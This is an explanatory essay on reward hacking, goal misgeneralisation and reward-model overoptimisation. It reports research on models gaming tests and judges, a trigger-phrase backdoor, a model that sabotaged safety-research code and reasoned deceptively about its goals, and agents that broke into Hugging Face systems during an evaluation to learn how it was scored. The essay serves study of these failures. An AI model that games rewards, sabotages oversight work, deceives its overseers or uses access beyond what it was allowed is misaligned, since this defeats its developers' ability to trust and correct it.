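Here too, repeated selection can create new abilities. Each round of RLVR only selects among attempts that the current model wrote, but this changes the model, so it writes different attempts in the next round. In the grammar experiment, thousands of these rounds led from single contractions to macros that the base model had never seen.

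## What do models do when the training objective and the intended goal differ?

In Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar experiment, an answer could earn the full reward even if its intermediate steps broke the rules, so the training objective differed from the intended goal. A network can also fail to learn the intended goal when the reward is correct in every training case, because several goals may fit those cases.

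Suppose a company trains a model to judge whether programs are correct, and rewards it when its verdict matches an engineer's. If the engineer overlooks certain bugs, the reward is wrong for those programs, and the model can earn more by overlooking the same bugs. Researchers call exploiting a flawed objective in this way reward hacking. Now suppose the engineer judges every training program correctly but would be fooled by harder ones. A model that reports whether the code is correct and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict would then earn the same reward throughout training. If the model learns to predict the engineer, it will skilfully reproduce the engineer's mistakes on the harder programs, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

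*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves results for two kinds of evaluator error. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every agent that earns the most reward under all conditions will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside the training data, training may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answers, but it doesn't have to. A more accurate reward would help in the first case but change nothing in the second, because there the reward is already accurate on every training example.

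Researchers do not always distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralization. For instance, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives "goal misgeneralization" as another name for reward hacking.

### Goodhart's law and the gold reward

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A school's exam results may be a good measure of its teaching until the school starts drilling its pupils for the exam.

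Some errors in a reward give a model nothing to exploit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy reward equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every answer but harmless, because it still ranks the answers correctly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, calls a reward misspecified when it fails to preserve the true order of preference. For example, giving ten extra points only to answers containing the word "certainly" can change that order, and a model can exploit the error by using the word.

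Measuring the damage would normally take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by letting a reward model, a network that scores answers, play the part of the humans:

1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters defined the true reward.
2. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the better one in each.
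3. Proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from these comparisons.
4. The researchers optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both scores.

One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It leaves the weights alone but changes which answers come out. The KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the old one is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward closely followed

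R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors drag it down. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value of zero at d = α/β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, those points are d = 5 and d = 10. A worse proxy, with β = 0.25, reaches its peak much sooner:

| d | Samples needed (n) | True reward, β = 0.1 | True reward, β = 0.25 |
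|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | −15 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed it with up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The last two rows are therefore extrapolated from the formula. With a proxy as good as the one in the third column, best-of-n sampling would never reach the peak in practice, because that would take 200 billion answers to a single question.

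For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same gain in reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using this divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If the longer answer was nearly always the better one in its training data, for example, a proxy may go on rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise that varies just as much, and both follow a bell curve. An answer 4 points above average on the proxy will then be about 2 points above average on the true reward. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still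 means a better answer on average.

Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. A penalty on divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

### How well has the curve held up?

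The rise and fall also occurs in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments serve as the gold reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall in standard best-of-n sampling and proposed a remedy based on pessimism, a reinforcement-learning principle that lowers uncertain estimates.

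The curve can also take other shapes. Khalaf and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore keep rising, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. They call their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which is too strong, since one of the four cases is steady improvement.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the rising part. The best of N independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and picking it costs a divergence of about log N. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the divergence. They prove that the gain can never exceed

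σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons behind the proxy, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further optimisation has nothing left to gain. More data raises this ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40%.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, log M for 99.0%, and M itself for only 57.1%. With noisy comparisons, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. These results are strong evidence of steeply diminishing returns. They barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, except for the larger proxies, where statistical tests on noise-free comparisons favoured √(log M).

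The theory doesn't explain the fall. To show that the ceiling can be reached, Aouad and colleagues assume a proxy that gives the best possible estimate from the data. Optimising such a proxy too hard wastes effort but does no harm. A fall requires a proxy whose estimates are systematically wrong for the answers it ranks highest.

Optimising a proxy reward can reduce accuracy almost from the start of training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model by GRPO on a proxy reward. Its answers gained citations, legal jargon and an average of 86 words, but its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. In a smaller test set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, with no sign of an initial rise. The divergence at step 45 was only about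 0.007 nats. Training software often reports divergence per token, so this figure may not be comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, but it is a reason not to treat a small divergence as proof of safety.

Reward hacking can occur without any change to a model's weights. Wahi describes a production system that automatically revised its own prompt to score better with a language model acting as judge. After one revision adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

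All the fitted curves are limited because the gold reward is itself a model or an automatic judge, so they measure only how far a proxy departs from another program. Gao and colleagues say their experiment leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what people want.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation are in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent earned its reward by touching a coin at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies skilfully, but it often ran straight past the coin to the end of the level. In another experiment, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the same corner of a maze. When the researchers put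 the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner.

The reward was correct in every training level, but it was the same for "get the coin" and "go right". Shortcuts in image classifiers arise in much the same way, but here the agent keeps its ability to plan and act, and uses it to pursue an unintended goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization*, also from 2022, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, collected more varied examples. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it wasn't given, alongside a partner that visited them correctly. The agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers swapped in a partner that took the wrong order, the agent still followed it and repeatedly incurred penalties. Another example used Gopher, a language model, without reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained worked examples in which an assistant asked for the values of the unknowns before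 evaluating a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still produced a needless question before answering.

Friedl and colleagues define the idea by two requirements. In training, the agent must perform as well as possible on the training objective. In the new conditions, it must perform as well as possible on some other goal and very badly on the training objective. An agent that bumps into walls fails the second requirement because it isn't competently pursuing any goal.

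They also prove that a training method may return an agent with the wrong goal if the training data fit two goals equally well and the method might return any agent that performs optimally on those data. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. Real training methods have an inductive bias, so the useful questions are which goal that bias favours and whether developers can remove the ambiguity.

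### Looking for the cases that separate two goals

Including a few training cases in which the goals conflict may not be enough to fix the problem, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training mazes, an agent that always runs to the corner gets an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could therefore leave that behaviour in place.

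Their alternative uses regret, which is the best reward available in a level minus the reward the agent gets. An adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores cheese has low regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret elsewhere, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese away. The guarantee follows in a few steps:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret everywhere.
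2. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
3. An agent within ε of that minimum has an average regret of at most ε in any mixture of levels, including whatever it meets after training.

In their experiments, ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced the right goal in two of three grid worlds only when about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so the threshold evidently depends on the task. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method produced the right goal at 1%. When the most flexible adversary was given each level's true best score, training produced the right goal in all three worlds even if only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

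When the best possible score is unknown, the adversary has to estimate it from the agent's own past results. This worked poorly in a game where a mouse collects keys to open chests. Chests were scarce in the levels that distinguished the goals, so the agent rarely got a high score and the estimated regret was low. Ordinary training did better in this game than training with the most flexible adversary.

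The method also assumes that the reward is correct in unusual levels, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that designers may have specified it badly there. An adversary can't fix a wrong reward, and by concentrating on those levels it might lead the agent to find flaws in the reward that ordinary training would not have exposed.

### Can the learned goal be predicted from the training?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use a description of an agent's training to predict what it would pursue. Their agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching one object, such as a red cross. Some then had a second round of training with a different object. The main analysis covered 108 agents, and a further set trained with distracting objects in the maze brought the total to 298. Brown and Young tested each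 agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairings of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

Training did not reward consistent choices between two objects, but the agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of pairs held back from the fitting. Because the scores were fitted to observed choices, this figure measures how consistent the preferences are, not how accurately they can be predicted from training alone.

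Agents generalised more by shape than by colour. Preferences from the first round persisted through the second. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more but learned less about the new goal's other feature.

Brown and Young reproduce these effects with a simple model. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object changes only that object's features, until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2, all values start at zero, and the features learn equally fast:

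| | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After further training on a black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Training on a black cross only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second round, the cross already supplies half the target, so black gains only 0.5 instead of the 1 it would have gained without the first round. An agent with these values would prefer a red cross (2.5) to the black cross it has just trained on (2). Reversing the two rounds would reverse that preference. The full model also lets some features learn faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another.

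The model of the agents' choices was more accurate than all the simpler alternatives. When fitted only to agents with one round of training, it could still predict the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last round did worse, but one that ignored the order of the rounds did nearly as well as the full model.

In this small world, people can partly predict the learned goal from the training. The world was designed to allow this, with every object combining a few known features. The study used one network design and one random seed per agent. For a language model, nobody has a list of the features that matter, and training has far more than two stages.

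### Is reward what a trained system aims at?

It's tempting to assume that a system trained on reward wants reward. The researcher Alex Turner argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay from 2022. In its simplest form, the update in reinforcement learning is

change in weights = step size × advantage × slope of log P(action)

where P(action) is the probability the network gave to what it did. As in GRPO, the reward enters through the advantage. The update strengthens whatever computation produced a rewarded action, and that computation need not represent reward. In CoinRun it was something like "go right". Turner's picture is of a chisel, which shapes a statue without becoming what the statue is about.

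The sphere-following agent had learned to follow its partner, and it kept doing so while its reward went down. If it had been aiming at reward, it should have stopped.

But the argument shows only that a system need not aim at reward, and some systems plainly do. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns to predict rewards and searches for moves that lead to high ones. Best-of-n sampling also picks the answer with the highest reward score, whatever the underlying language model has learned.

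Broader training may also favour systems that model their reward. "Go right" fails as soon as some coins are on the left, and the regret-based adversary is designed to find such cases. It can never find a case in which "do whatever earns reward" loses reward. More varied training therefore rules out more wrong goals, but it cannot rule out this one or separate it from the intended goal. Whether a network learns to pursue reward depends on its inductive bias and on whether it has enough information about its training to infer how it is scored. A mouse in a grid world has no such information, but a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about how people train and test language models.

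A recent incident suggests that this can happen in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to find the answers. They must have represented the scorer in some form to look for information about it.

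A high score may not have been their final aim, because knowing how a test is scored is useful for almost any purpose that passing it would serve, including completing the assigned task. Motives are also hard to infer from a model's written reasoning, which Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues found does not always determine what the model does. Still, the incident counts against any version of Turner's view in which capable systems would have no interest in how they are scored.

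### How narrow training spreads

Training a model to do one harmful thing can change its behaviour in areas the training didn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

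The control experiments are more informative than the headline rate, which depends heavily on the choice of questions. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the fine-tuned model showed no such change, even though the assistant's code was the same in both sets. The change seems to have depended on what the code implied about whoever supplied it. "Write insecure code when asked for help" and "harm the user" both fit the original examples, and the model partly generalised in the second way. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model gave hostile answers mostly when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could have missed the problem entirely.

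In these experiments, people wrote the bad behaviour into the training data. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether reward hacking could have the same effect. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to make programming tests report success without solving the problem. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where those tricks worked.

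At about the time the model learned to cheat, its other bad behaviour also increased, although nobody had trained it to behave that way. When the researchers asked it to help with code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time by writing a deliberately weak detector of reward hacking. When simply asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half its responses, planning to appear safe while hiding other aims.

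The researchers designed the set-up to produce cheating, supplying the tricks and picking vulnerable tasks, so these rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary training leads to such behaviour. But the experiment does establish that, under realistic training conditions, learning to cheat on tests can cause sabotage and deception elsewhere.

After ordinary safety training, in which raters reward good answers in chat-style conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in some programming tasks, where it acted more independently. This is another case of goal misgeneralisation, because the training gave the same reward to a model that behaved well everywhere and one that behaved well only in chats.

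Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. With the third, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. It works on the same principle as the computer security class in the study by Betley and colleagues. If the instructions permit cheating, cheating no longer implies that the model is the sort of system that breaks rules.

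Inoculation changes what else a model learns from being rewarded for exploiting tests. It doesn't fix the reward, and the model goes on exploiting the tests and writing programs that don't work. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues also argue in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common interventions can leave emergent misalignment in place, hidden until something in the context triggers it.
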